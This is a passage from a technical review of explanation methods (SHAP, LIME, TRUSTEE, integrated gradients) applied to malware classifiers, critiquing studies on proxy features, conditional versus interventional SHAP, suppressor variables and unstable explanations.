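One of these sequences, 01 05 05 07 03 08, is part of a code that marks a certificate as suitable for time stamps. In one run with 40 percent of the benign programs packed, this sequence occurred in 67 percent of the packed benign programs, 61 percent of the unpacked benign ones and 4 percent of the malware. Another sequence gives "US" as the country in a certificate. Such sequences remained at the top even when every program was packed.

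This shift is the study's most useful result. Balancing the collection for packing removed one proxy, but the classifiers then relied on another. The wild dataset probably contains more proxies, so balancing it for certificates as well might only make the classifiers rely on yet another.

Mohammed and Zhang repeated the experiments with XGBoost, a method that combines hundreds of decision trees, and again found mostly certificate bytes in the mixes with packed benign programs. The results for the mix without packed benign programs are suspect because the published XGBoost features and importance scores match TabNet's to three decimal places in all five runs. Two such different classifiers are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the table probably contains a copying error, and the QQSV result still needs to be replicated.

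### Testing the 85 to 90 percent estimate

Mohammed and Zhang estimate that 85 to 90 percent of the features that TRUSTEE marked as important did not reflect malicious behaviour, but they do not publish the count behind this figure. They do list the top three features of every run for three of the six mixes, 45 entries in all. Thirteen of these, or 29 percent, are sequences of processor instructions, which they interpret as behavioural. In the mix where 80 percent of the benign programs were packed, seven of the 15 entries were such sequences. Weighting all 45 entries by importance lowers the behavioural share to 19 percent, which is still above the 10 to 15 percent that the estimate implies.

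The bigger problem is deciding what counts as behaviour. Mohammed and Zhang call QQSV, a sequence of four push instructions, a compiler trace. They count "push, jmp, push, push" as behavioural, although it is no closer to stealing a password or encrypting a file. If the same standard applied to both, nearly all of the top features would be artefacts. The percentage therefore depends heavily on the experts' judgement, and the paper does not report how often they agreed. Two experts could have sorted the features separately, without knowing which class each feature was more common in.

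The lack of unpacked malware further limits the conclusion. Packing hid much of the malware's own code in all six mixes, so the classifiers could learn little about malicious behaviour from it. The experiments show that classifiers use proxies when behaviour is mostly hidden, but not that they would rely on proxies instead of behaviour if it were visible. Testing this would require a mix of unpacked malware and unpacked benign programs, which cannot be built from the wild dataset.

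All of the findings also depend on a single surrogate method. A surrogate tree can reach the same verdicts as the classifier in a different way, and it may not match them reliably. Jacobs and colleagues measure fidelity with the F1 score between the tree's answers and the classifier's, but Mohammed and Zhang give no such score for their trees. *AI/ML for Network Security* also warns that although evidence of a shortcut counts against a classifier, the lack of one in the tree does not show that the classifier is sound. In a related field, *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) found that TRUSTEE and SHAP gave conflicting explanations for most of the models it tested.

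A fidelity score is most needed for the team's last experiment, which used EMBER, an older public collection of Windows programs. In one run, the tree gave all the importance to a measure of randomness in the file's bytes, and in another to GetDC, a Windows function for drawing on the screen. In a third, it split the importance between the number of web addresses and the frequency of one byte value. Mohammed and Zhang conclude that the classifiers depend on a single strong feature. It seems more likely that the trees were too simple to describe the classifiers, since an XGBoost model with 500 trees and over 95 percent accuracy would rarely rely on just one feature.

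The evidence that the classifier relies on QQSV and the certificate bytes is stronger. Both separate the classes well in the counts, and the leading features changed with the mixes. But a feature can separate the classes without the classifier using it, so this evidence is still indirect.

### Empty space left by the compiler

Some classifiers read a file's raw bytes, so even unused parts of the file can become proxies. A Windows program is divided into sections that must start at regular intervals, and the compiler fills the gaps between them, known as slack space, with bytes that do nothing. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) measured how much attribution fell on these bytes in two neural networks, MalConv and BBDNN.

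They used integrated gradients, a method that starts from an empty input and moves towards the real file in small steps (50 in this study). At each step, it measures how strongly the network's output responds to each byte, and the average becomes the basis of that byte's attribution. For a region $R$ of the file, such as the slack space, the team calculated

$$r_R = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \frac{\lVert a_R(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert a(x) \rVert^2}$$

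Here $X$ is the set of files, $a(x)$ is the list of attributions for file $x$, and $a_R(x)$ contains only those in the region. The double bars with the exponent denote the sum of the squared attributions. If a file had four bytes with attributions of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and only the first was slack, the slack share would be 9/12, or 75 percent. Without squaring it would be 50 percent, so squaring increases the share of regions with a few very high values.

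| Network | Files | Code | Slack space | DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 54% | 26% | 5% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% |
| BBDNN | Benign | 48% | 41% | 2% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% |

Code received the largest share of attribution in every case, but for benign files, BBDNN attributed nearly as much to slack space. The DOS header, a leftover from the operating system that preceded Windows, received little.

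Perasso and colleagues treat attribution on slack space as proof that the networks use it, but the attribution could also come from their choice of starting point. They start from an empty input made up of a special symbol that means "no byte". Slack space usually contains zeros, which the networks treat as a different symbol, so moving from the empty input to the real file changes the slack space too. If the starting point had contained the same zeros in the slack space, those positions would have received exactly zero attribution.

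The comparison between benign and malicious files is also uncertain. The 210 benign files all came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation, while the 210 malicious ones came from a research collection, with 30 files from each of seven types. Microsoft's programs may have more slack space. The team did not adjust for the size of each region and acknowledges that larger sections contribute more to the total. A share of 26 percent would be unremarkable if slack space made up a quarter of the bytes.

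The study could not test certificate bytes properly either. Data after the last section received no attribution, but most of the files were longer than the one megabyte that MalConv reads, and BBDNN reads only 100 kilobytes.

### Events that identify the machine

Dynamic features can also contain proxies, because they record details of the computer on which the program ran. Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues (2023) encountered this in *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI*, which used logs from Event Tracing for Windows, a built-in system that records file, registry, process and network activity. They ran 700 malicious programs in a virtual machine and 699 benign ones on ordinary computers.

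One proxy was obvious before the team trained anything. File paths in the malware logs contained "HarddiskVolume2", while those in the benign logs contained "HarddiskVolume3", so a classifier could have labeled every program correctly from that one digit. The team therefore discarded file names and kept only the number of times each type of event occurred.

The resulting classifier still reached 100 percent accuracy. SHAP explanations of the benign programs showed that all of them had zero file and registry events. That was implausible because the programs included Microsoft Word and Google Chrome, which constantly open files. The logging system had been overwriting events before it could save them. After the team improved the logging and recorded the benign programs again, accuracy was 99.6 percent. The team does not mention running both classes on the same type of machine, so the difference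 between virtual and ordinary computers may still be raising this figure.

A second collection gives much better evidence. It contains 148 benign and 148 malicious scripts for PowerShell, a Windows tool for automating tasks. The first classifier again scored 100 percent, and SHAP ranked four types of file event highest. Benign scripts had far more of each, so Gwak and colleagues recorded the scripts again in shared environments. The table gives the average number of events per script.

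| Event | Benign, before | Malicious, before | Benign, after | Malicious, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file's extended attributes | 78.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Send a file-system control request | 235 | 23.4 | 34.7 | 35.6 |
| Read a file's security settings | 293 | 31.8 | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| Create a file name | 244 | 33.2 | 51.9 | 151 |

The large differences in the first three rows almost disappeared, and the difference in the fourth reversed. Accuracy fell to 85 percent. Since the scripts had not changed, the recording conditions must have produced most of the original differences. The 15-point drop is a rough measure of how much the proxy had inflated accuracy.

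The direction of the difference revealed the problem, because it is hard to explain why malicious scripts would create so few files. An analyst who saw only the names of the top features might have accepted these events as signs of an attack, since malware does create files and check their security settings.

### A DOS message as evidence of ransomware

The top feature in *MLRan* (Onwuegbuche, Olaoluwa and colleagues, 2025) should have raised similar doubts. The team ran 2,330 ransomware samples and 2,550 benign programs in a sandbox, reduced 6.4 million features to 483 and trained a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The model reached 98 percent accuracy on the newest fifth of the samples.

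SHAP ranked the string "!this program cannot be run in dos mode" first. The message is in the DOS header of most Windows programs, and DOS displays it if someone tries to run the program there. The exclamation mark is an accident like QQSV, because it is the last byte of the instruction before the message. Onwuegbuche and colleagues interpret the string as a sign of "executables designed for modern systems", which they call a common trait of ransomware, but it is equally common in ordinary Windows software.

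For example, the classifier labelled a benign program ransomware with a probability of 87 percent. In LIME's explanation, the DOS message had a weight of 0.26 towards ransomware. High-entropy packing and memory that a program can both write to and execute counted towards benign, even though both features describe what malware might do.

This explanation is probably faithful, but the team misinterpreted it. A logistic regression is already a weighted sum, so LIME and SHAP are less prone to error here than with a neural network, and the team could check the result against the classifier's own weights.

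One possible reason the message is more common in ransomware is that many of the benign downloads are installers. Some popular installers are compiled with Delphi, which traditionally puts a different message in the DOS header, "This program must be run under Win32". Counting the two messages in each class would be a quick test.

Another feature seems to identify the sandbox. When LIME explained a ransomware sample that the classifier missed, one feature that counted towards ransomware was reading a registry entry for a user's profile folder. The entry's name contains a long number that Windows generates for each installation. Looking up the folder may be real behaviour, but the same action on another computer would produce a different name, which would not match the feature. Replacing the number with a general term such as "administrator" would preserve the behaviour and remove the link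 to the machine.

### Whether packing should count as a wrong answer

The DOS message and the hard disk number are unrelated to malice. Packing is harder to judge because malicious intent is one of its causes. Malware authors often pack a program to hide a harmful payload from antivirus products. An experienced analyst would treat an unusual packer as a reason to look more closely.

Packing still does not make the label correct. If someone packs a calculator, it remains a calculator, and if someone unpacks ransomware, it still encrypts documents. By that standard packing is a proxy, and an explanation that highlights it has not found the true cause. The classifier may nevertheless be right to give it some weight, and how much depends on how common packing is in each class:

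$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{packed})}{P(\text{benign} \mid \text{packed})} = \frac{P(\text{packed} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{packed} \mid \text{benign})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{benign})}$$

Suppose a program is equally likely to be malicious or benign. In Aghakhani and colleagues' commercial data, packing rates reached 75 percent for malware and 50 percent for benign programs. At those rates, learning that a program is packed raises the probability that it is malicious from 50 to 60 percent. They also cite a study of three million downloads in which 58 percent of malicious and 54 percent of benign files used known packers. At those rates, the probability rises to only 52 percent. In the mix without packed benign programs, every packed program was malicious, so a classifier trained on that mix learns a real connection but greatly exaggerates its strength.

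Commercial antivirus engines have also treated packing as a sign of malice. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted thousands of packed programs to six engines that use machine learning on static features. One engine flagged 79 percent of the benign programs packed with Themida and 78 percent of the malicious ones. The other engines and packers also had nearly equal rates for both classes, so the verdicts on these files gave almost no information about whether a program was malicious.

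Certificate features can also be proxies, in this case for benign software. A valid signature is reasonable evidence that a program comes from an identifiable company, although Aghakhani and colleagues note that malware such as Stuxnet also had valid signatures. The features in Mohammed and Zhang's experiments are weaker evidence because they record only that certain bytes are present. An attacker can copy those bytes into a malicious file without having a valid signature.

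An explanation that highlights packing would match a reference drawn from the ATT&CK catalogue, which lists software packing among attackers' techniques. It would not match at all if experts had marked only the code that encrypts files. For a dropper, a program whose main job is to unpack and launch other malware, the encrypted payload is close to the true cause of the label, though ordinary installers also unpack and launch other programs.

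The fairest solution is to score packing separately, as concealment. The score against the true cause then includes only harmful behaviour, and a separate figure shows how often explanations pointed to concealment. Testing whether the classifier gives packing too much weight requires a test set in which packing is as common in each class as it is in real use.

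## When the explanation credits a feature the classifier does not use

If a classifier relies on a proxy, such as packing or certificate bytes, a faithful explanation identifies it. But SHAP can also credit a feature that the classifier ignores, if that feature is correlated with one the classifier uses. Whether this happens depends on how SHAP fills in absent features. Mohseni and colleagues argue that neither of the two main ways of doing so gives a reliable account of malware on its own.

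### Interventional and conditional SHAP

Both versions calculate $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are known, by averaging over possible values of the other features. Interventional SHAP takes those values from any file in a background collection, while conditional SHAP takes them only from files that share the known values:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

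Here $x_S$ contains the known feature values of the file being explained, and $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the features whose values are treated as unknown. If we know only that the file was packed with UPX, conditional SHAP fills in byte statistics from other UPX-packed files, while interventional SHAP fills them in from any file, packed or not.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one, which is much easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the interventional version was the better definition. They distinguish an object's properties from the numbers entered into the classifier. Packing a file changes its entropy, imports and sections together, but one can change a single input number and leave the rest alone. The classifier's output depends only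 on these numbers, so Janzing and colleagues measure a feature's effect by setting its value and letting the others vary as they normally do.

### A classifier that reads one feature

Suppose each of 1,000 files has two yes-or-no features. $B$ is 1 if the file lacks debug information, and $R$ is 1 if it imports an encryption function.

| | Encryption import ($R=1$) | No encryption import ($R=0$) |
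|---|---|---|
| No debug information ($B=1$) | 450 | 50 |
| Debug information ($B=0$) | 50 | 450 |

The classifier outputs $B$ and ignores $R$. Half of all files lack debug information, so $P(B=1) = 0.5$. Among files with the encryption import, the share is 450 out of 500, so $P(B=1 \mid R=1) = 0.9$. For a file where both features are 1, the two versions give these values:

| Known features | Conditional value | Interventional value |
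|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $B$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $R$ only | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

They differ only when $R$ alone is known. Conditional SHAP then expects an output of 0.9, because most files with the encryption import also lack debug information. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can join gives

$$\phi_B^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.9)\bigr] = 0.30$$

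$$\phi_R^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.9 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = 0.20$$

Interventional SHAP gives $B$ the full 0.50 and $R$ nothing.

The conditional explanation could easily mislead an analyst who compares it with the true cause. If the file is ransomware, the encryption import is a sign of what the file does, and the import receives 40 percent of the credit. The explanation looks like a partial match, although the classifier would give the same verdict without the import.

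### Four lemmas about malware features

Mohseni and colleagues prove four lemmas, one about interventional SHAP and three about conditional SHAP. They acknowledge that the underlying problems were already known, and their contribution is to work them out for the features of Windows programs.

The first lemma concerns the mixtures that interventional SHAP creates by combining some features of the file being explained with features of other files. If the two sets of features are statistically dependent, these mixtures cannot have the same distribution as real files. For example, a mixture might have the headers of a packed program and the byte statistics of an unpacked one. The classifier has learned nothing about such inputs, so its output may be arbitrary.

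The lemma proves only that interventional SHAP tests the classifier on feature combinations with the wrong frequency. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that no real program would have these combinations, which does not follow. In the worked example, interventional SHAP pairs the encryption import with debug information half the time, compared with 10 percent in the collection. All four combinations exist in real files, and the attributions describe the classifier exactly. The combinations cause problems when they fall outside the training data and the classifier behaves erratically there, which the team did not measure. Tests that delete highlighted features have the same problem.

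The second lemma is about redundancy. Suppose that $m$ features each reveal the same underlying fact, such as whether a file is packed, and the classifier uses only one of them. Conditional SHAP then gives every one of them

$$\phi_j^{\text{cond}} = \frac{f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{m}$$

In each ordering, the first of the $m$ identical features to join gets all the credit, and the rest get none. Each comes first in $1/m$ of the orderings, so they share the credit equally. If the encryption import in the example were a perfect copy of $B$, each would receive 0.25. With ten such features, the one the classifier uses would receive only 0.05. A feature's rank therefore depends partly on how many other columns record the same thing.

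Real features are seldom perfect copies, so the third lemma covers an unused feature that is merely correlated with a used one. If the classifier's output is $g(B)$, the unused feature receives

$$\phi_R^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\Bigr)$$

With the numbers above, this is (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.20. Janzing and colleagues had already shown the case of a perfect copy.

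According to the fourth lemma, the sign of this credit can reverse when the data change. Suppose a second collection contains a lot of commercial encryption software, which keeps its debug information. $P(B=1)$ is still 0.5, but $P(B=1 \mid R=1)$ is now 0.2. For the same file and the same classifier, $R$ receives half of 0.2 − 0.5, or −0.15, so the encryption import now appears as evidence against malware instead of evidence for it. $B$ receives 0.65. The interventional values are still 0.50 for $B$ and 0 for $R$.

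These three results are correct for exact conditional SHAP, which standard software usually does not compute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that the conditional averages are hard to estimate. With thousands of features, hardly any other file shares all the known values, so an analyst has to model how the features depend on each other.

According to its documentation, the SHAP program for tree models uses the interventional version by default if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, when a tree splits on an absent feature, the program follows both branches and weights each by the number of training files that went down it. If no tree splits on a feature, as with the encryption import in the example, adding that feature changes nothing in either calculation, so its attribution is zero.

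### How strongly the features depend on each other

Mohseni and colleagues trained two kinds of tree-based detector, LightGBM and XGBoost, on three collections of Windows programs: EMBER2024, its predecessor EMBER-2018, and BODMAS. The detectors were accurate, with AUCs from 0.953 to 0.996. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious file above a random benign one.

The team first measured how closely groups of features are related by averaging the absolute correlations between every pair of groups in EMBER-2018 and BODMAS. The strongest cluster contained byte counts, byte entropy and text strings, with weaker links to section and header features. This is expected, since packing or a change of compiler affects all of these at once.

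For EMBER2024, the team used a different measure, interaction information, which is how much more two feature groups reveal about the label together than separately. The highest values, about 0.20 bits, were among the headers, imports, digital signatures and data directories (a table that locates other parts of the file). The team concludes that EMBER2024 mainly has synergy, meaning its features are informative in combination, while the other two collections mainly have redundancy. But the team ran only one measure on each collection, and correlation cannot detect synergy, so the contrast may come from the measures rather than the data.

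Synergy also doesn't establish the condition in the first lemma. The earlier planted rule requires both encryption and backup deletion, so the two features are synergistic even if they occur independently. In that case, interventional SHAP would create no unrealistic mixtures. The features of a real program are almost certainly dependent, but the EMBER2024 figures are not the right evidence for that.

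Mohseni and colleagues describe these measurements as verifying the first, third and fourth lemmas. The measurements confirm at most that the features are dependent, as the lemmas require. The team did not calculate the credit assigned to a feature that the classifier is known not to use, or look for a feature whose credit reversed sign.

### Duplicated features and the question of retraining

The second experiment was meant to test the redundancy lemma. The team added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018 and measured how much credit the originals lost:

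$$D = 1 - \frac{\sum_i A_i^{\text{after}}}{\sum_i A_i^{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_i$ is the credit of original feature $i$. In a test with 20 features and one copy of each, the originals' total credit fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5 percent compared with the 50 percent the lemma predicts. The copies received 2.262.

The team then increased the number of added copies from 0 to 100. The table summarises the loss of credit across these settings.

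| Detector | Mean loss | Median loss | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 44.6% | 44.3% | Settled between 40 and 50% |
| XGBoost | 37.9% | 28.9% | Over 80% for some groups, but a gain for others |

Accuracy did not change. Mohseni and colleagues write that they held the detectors fixed, and they conclude that SHAP alone caused the shift in credit.

However, the team almost certainly retrained the detectors. A trained tree model has no splits on columns added later, and both of the team's explanations for its results describe things that happen during training. The team says LightGBM's loss levelled off because additional copies enter few or no splits, and attributes XGBoost's erratic results to how it selects splits and breaks ties between identical columns.

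The figures also fit a retrained detector better than a fixed one. On a fixed detector, exact conditional SHAP would give each copy the same credit as its original, but the copies received about 10 percent more in total. Under the lemma, losses should also keep growing as copies are added, reaching 90 percent of a feature's credit with nine copies, but LightGBM's losses stayed near 45 percent. The paper doesn't name the version of SHAP the team used, but on a fixed detector neither setting of the standard tree program would have given the copies any credit.

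If the team retrained the detectors, the trees may really split on the copies. If training chose at random between a column and its copy, the trees would use each about half the time, and even a perfectly faithful explanation would show a loss of about 50 percent. Changing a copy alone would alter the output, so crediting the copy would be correct. The experiment therefore does not isolate the explanation method, and the close match with the lemma is weak evidence for it.

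The result still matters to analysts, because a strong signal can look weak when its attribution is split across several columns. Adding up the attributions of nearly identical columns before ranking them helps. A proper test of the lemma would keep the original detector, give it only the original columns, and have SHAP treat the copies as extra features. Interventional SHAP should then assign the copies zero attribution, and conditional SHAP should assign them half the credit.

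### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) respond to this kind of criticism in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* by arguing that the two versions of SHAP measure different things. Interventional SHAP credits only features that the model uses, which makes it "true to the model". Conditional SHAP is "true to the data" because it also credits unused features that carry information about the output.

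Interventional and conditional SHAP can give different credit to a feature that a model does not use. In one example, a linear model predicted whether people would die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not their body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit. Conditional SHAP gave it some, because it is correlated with features in the model. Conditional SHAP can therefore be useful, for instance, for checking whether a model that excludes a sensitive feature still depends on it indirectly.

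The team then compared the two versions on tasks with different aims. In one, a model predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, the team set the features to their averages one at a time, in order of SHAP value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. A rejected applicant wants to know what would change this model's decision, so crediting features it does not use would distract them.

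The other task was to find genes that affect how patients respond to a drug. The team took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They used a linear model that tends to include one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. However, interventional SHAP did about as well on a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

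Researchers disagree about whether to prefer interventional or conditional SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes Aas, Jullum and Løland's argument that interventional SHAP is unsuitable for risk management because unrealistic inputs can produce implausibly large attributions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious faults in both versions. The conditional version needs a further model of how the features are related, and the interventional version queries the classifier on inputs unlike its training data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes combining them, with separate parts for the model and for the dependence between features.

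Interventional SHAP is fairly clearly the better starting point for finding out what a malware classifier relies on, provided that someone checks whether its mixtures of feature values distort the result. Conditional SHAP can show that verdicts tend to coincide with encryption, but a match between its explanation and the true cause is weak evidence of what the classifier uses. Mohseni and colleagues are right that neither version is guaranteed to describe malicious behaviour, partly because the classifier may not respond to it.

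### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable causes the opposite problem. The classifier uses it to remove noise from another feature, so an explanation may credit it faithfully even though it has no association with the label.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) study a simple case with two features. The first is the signal plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. The second feature alone carries no information about the label, but subtracting it from the first recovers the signal perfectly.

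Something similar could happen in a sandbox. Suppose a ransomware program changes 400 files during a run, a benign program changes 100, and the two classes are equally common. Windows also changes between 0 and 500 files in the background, with every number equally likely. One feature counts all file changes and another counts only the background ones. A total of 450 could come from ransomware with 50 background changes or from a benign program with 350. A classifier that subtracts the background count from the total gets 400 or 100 and never confuses the two classes.

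For a ransomware run with 450 changes in all, 50 of them in the background, the score is 400, compared with an average of 250. The two versions of SHAP divide the difference of 150 as follows:

| Feature | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| All file changes | −50 | 75 |
| Background changes | 200 | 75 |

Interventional SHAP gives the total a negative value because 450 is below the average total of 500, and gives the background count a large positive value because 50 is well below the average of 250. An analyst might conclude that a quiet sandbox is a sign of ransomware. In a busy run of the same program, with 450 background changes, the background count would receive −200 instead. Conditional SHAP also credits the background count in the quiet run, because that count identifies which class the total came from.

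Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for both versions of SHAP in their own example and show that LIME and integrated gradients also assign importance to the suppressor. Looking only at the highest attributions doesn't help, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question what it means for a model to "use" such a feature. If the sandbox becomes busier, both counts rise by the same amount and the score stays the same. But if someone edits the background count alone, the score changes, so the classifier does rely on that count. An explanation that credits it is then faithful to the classifier, but it is a mistake to read the attributions as signs of malware.

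Haufe and colleagues want explanation methods to meet a stricter requirement, the statistical association property, under which a feature receives credit only if it is associated with the label. They argue that people assume this when they use an explanation to judge a model. For example, a doctor who learns that age was important to a model's diagnosis will probably assume that age is related to the disease, but the model may use age only to adjust a blood pressure reading, which normally rises with age.

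The requirement would also exclude some genuine causes if it were applied strictly to one feature at a time. If a program is malicious when exactly one of two settings is on, and all four combinations are equally common, neither setting alone is associated with the label, even though the two together determine it.

### Suppressors in the XAI-TRIS benchmark

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested whether suppressors also mislead explanation methods on neural networks in *XAI-TRIS*. They generated 64-by-64-pixel images containing T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In the simplest task, the shape determined the class. In another, the shapes appeared at random positions and angles. A third task combined both shapes so that neither shape alone determined the class. The correct explanation was always the pixels that formed the shapes.

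To create suppressors, the team blurred the background noise so that neighbouring pixels became correlated. A background pixel next to a shape then carried information about the noise on the shape, which a network could use to distinguish the shape from the noise. The team also used unblurred noise, which has no such correlations, and backgrounds from real photographs. They applied 16 explanation methods to three kinds of model and analysed only images that the models classified correctly.

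The explanations were usually worse with blurred noise than with unblurred noise. With blurred noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all 16 methods on two tasks, one with moving shapes and one with combined shapes. This may be partly because the shapes have sharp outlines, which suit an edge detector.

Comparing the backgrounds does not always isolate the effect of suppressors. The team adjusted the strength of the shapes to reach a minimum accuracy, so the moving shapes had a weight of 0.575 with unblurred noise but only 0.375 with blurred noise. A weaker signal could also make explanations worse. The task with combined shapes is better evidence, because its weight was 0.1 with both backgrounds.

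It is unknown how much suppressors matter for malware. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) notes that their effect is hard to estimate in practice and may vary greatly between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field. For malware, that could mean adding a known amount of background activity to sandbox records and checking whether an explanation credits it.

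Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, developed a method called PatternLocal to remove credit from suppressors. It starts with a local linear explanation, such as LIME's, whose output for an input $x$ is $\tilde y$. It then measures how each feature varies with that output among similar training examples. Without the adjustments that keep the estimate stable, the new attribution is

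$$a_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde y)}$$

In the sandbox example, the background count does not vary with the score, so its attribution would be zero over the whole collection. On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods for moving and combined shapes, although edge detectors matched or beat it for moving shapes on blurred backgrounds. PatternLocal needs enough training examples that resemble the input, and these may be hard to find for an unusual malware sample.

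This correction also brings back the earlier problem, because an unused feature can vary with the output. In the example with debug information, the same formula applied to the whole collection gives $B$ an attribution of 1 and gives the unused encryption import 0.8.

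## Ambiguous and unstable explanations

An ambiguous explanation doesn't single out any cause, so unlike one that credits the wrong feature, it gives the analyst nothing definite to test. Chen and colleagues used "ambiguous" for API-sequence pictures in which LIME highlighted too much to interpret. Explanations can also be ambiguous for other reasons, which call for different checks.

| Kind of ambiguity | Sign | Check |
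|---|---|---|
| Credit spread over many features | The top ten features hold only a small share of the total attribution | Remove larger and larger groups of features to see whether the classifier really uses that many |
| Different answers on repeated runs | The top features change although the file and classifier stay the same | Repeat the explanation with more perturbed copies |
| Disagreement between methods | Two methods give different top features for the same file and classifier | Work out what each method measures, then test both on a planted cause |
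| Features without meaning | An analyst cannot say what the top features represent | Trace them to the code or text that produced them |
| Several sufficient causes | Removing any one highlighted behaviour leaves the verdict unchanged | Remove the behaviours one at a time, then together |
| Memorised sample | The highlights cover most of the sample and do not recur in related ones | Retrain without the sample and classify it again |

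Mohammed and Zhang note that attributions can vary with sampling, small changes to the input and how training starts. Of these, only sampling variation comes entirely from the explanation method. LIME, for example, randomly perturbs copies of the input. If two features have coefficients of 0.30 and 0.26, each with a random error of about 0.04, their order will often change between runs. Using 16 times as many copies should cut the error to about 0.01 and make the order stable. If the true coefficients are equal, adding copies won't make the order stable, and the analyst should report a tie.

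A correct explanation can look unstable when a label has several sufficient causes. Suppose a classifier flags any app that sends premium-rate messages or uploads the user's contacts, and an app does both. SHAP gives each behaviour half the credit. Anchor instead searches for a rule that determines the verdict whatever the other features are. It could return sending the messages on one run and uploading the contacts on the next, and both rules would be correct.

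Memorisation is a property of the classifier, so another explanation method won't resolve it. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) reviews several definitions. The usual one for a labelled sample $x$ compares classifiers trained with and without it:

$$\text{mem}(x) = P(\text{correct label} \mid x \text{ in training}) - P(\text{correct label} \mid x \text{ left out})$$

If 99 percent of the classifiers trained with a sample label it correctly, but only 20 percent of those trained without it do, the score is 0.79. Malware collections contain many near-copies, so the test should also leave the sample's near-copies out of training. Otherwise the classifier could still recognise the sample from one of them.

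### Five methods on Android malware

*Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020) was an early attempt to measure these problems. Fan, Wei and colleagues used five collections of Android malware, with 1,260 to 9,133 samples each, and 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They described each app by 295 yes-or-no features, mostly the functions it calls and the permissions it requests. They trained random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) to detect malware and identify its family.

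The team compared LIME, SHAP and Anchor with two other methods. LORE trains a small decision tree on altered copies of the app and turns it into a rule, while LEMNA fits a mixture of several linear models. To compare two lists of top features, $A$ and $B$, the team used the Dice coefficient:

$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

For the same app and forest, the average overlap between explanation methods stayed below 0.3, which means fewer than two shared features in lists of five. In one app, the permission to read text messages was evidence of malware in LIME's explanation but evidence against it in SHAP's.

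Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the explanations' length. LORE's rules averaged only three or four features, and a four-feature rule cannot have an overlap score above 0.33 with a list of 20 features. But its score with a list of five could reach 0.89, so length doesn't explain the low overlap between short lists.

To measure stability, the team trained forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and compared each method's explanations of the same app across them. Their robustness score is the average overlap between an app's explanation and those of other apps with the same predicted family, minus its overlap with those of apps from other families. The table shows robustness scores for one collection of 36 families, with five features listed in each explanation.

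| Method | Stability | Overlap within family | Overlap with other families | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | About 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| SHAP | About 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Anchor | Below 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| LORE | Below 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| LEMNA | Below 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Fan and colleagues blame low stability on the explanation methods because the forests performed almost identically. But the forests were trained separately, so even perfectly faithful explanations could differ a little. The high scores of LIME and SHAP suggest that the forests were indeed similar. The team also observes that LORE gives considerably different results when run twice on the same model, and that LEMNA starts its calculation from random values. They publish no stability score for repeated runs on a single forest, which would have shown whether the methods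 themselves were unstable.

The robustness score is harder to interpret. SHAP scored 0.875 for one malware family and 0.097 for another, but the difference may come from the families themselves, because members of the same family can carry different harmful code, and their explanations should then differ.

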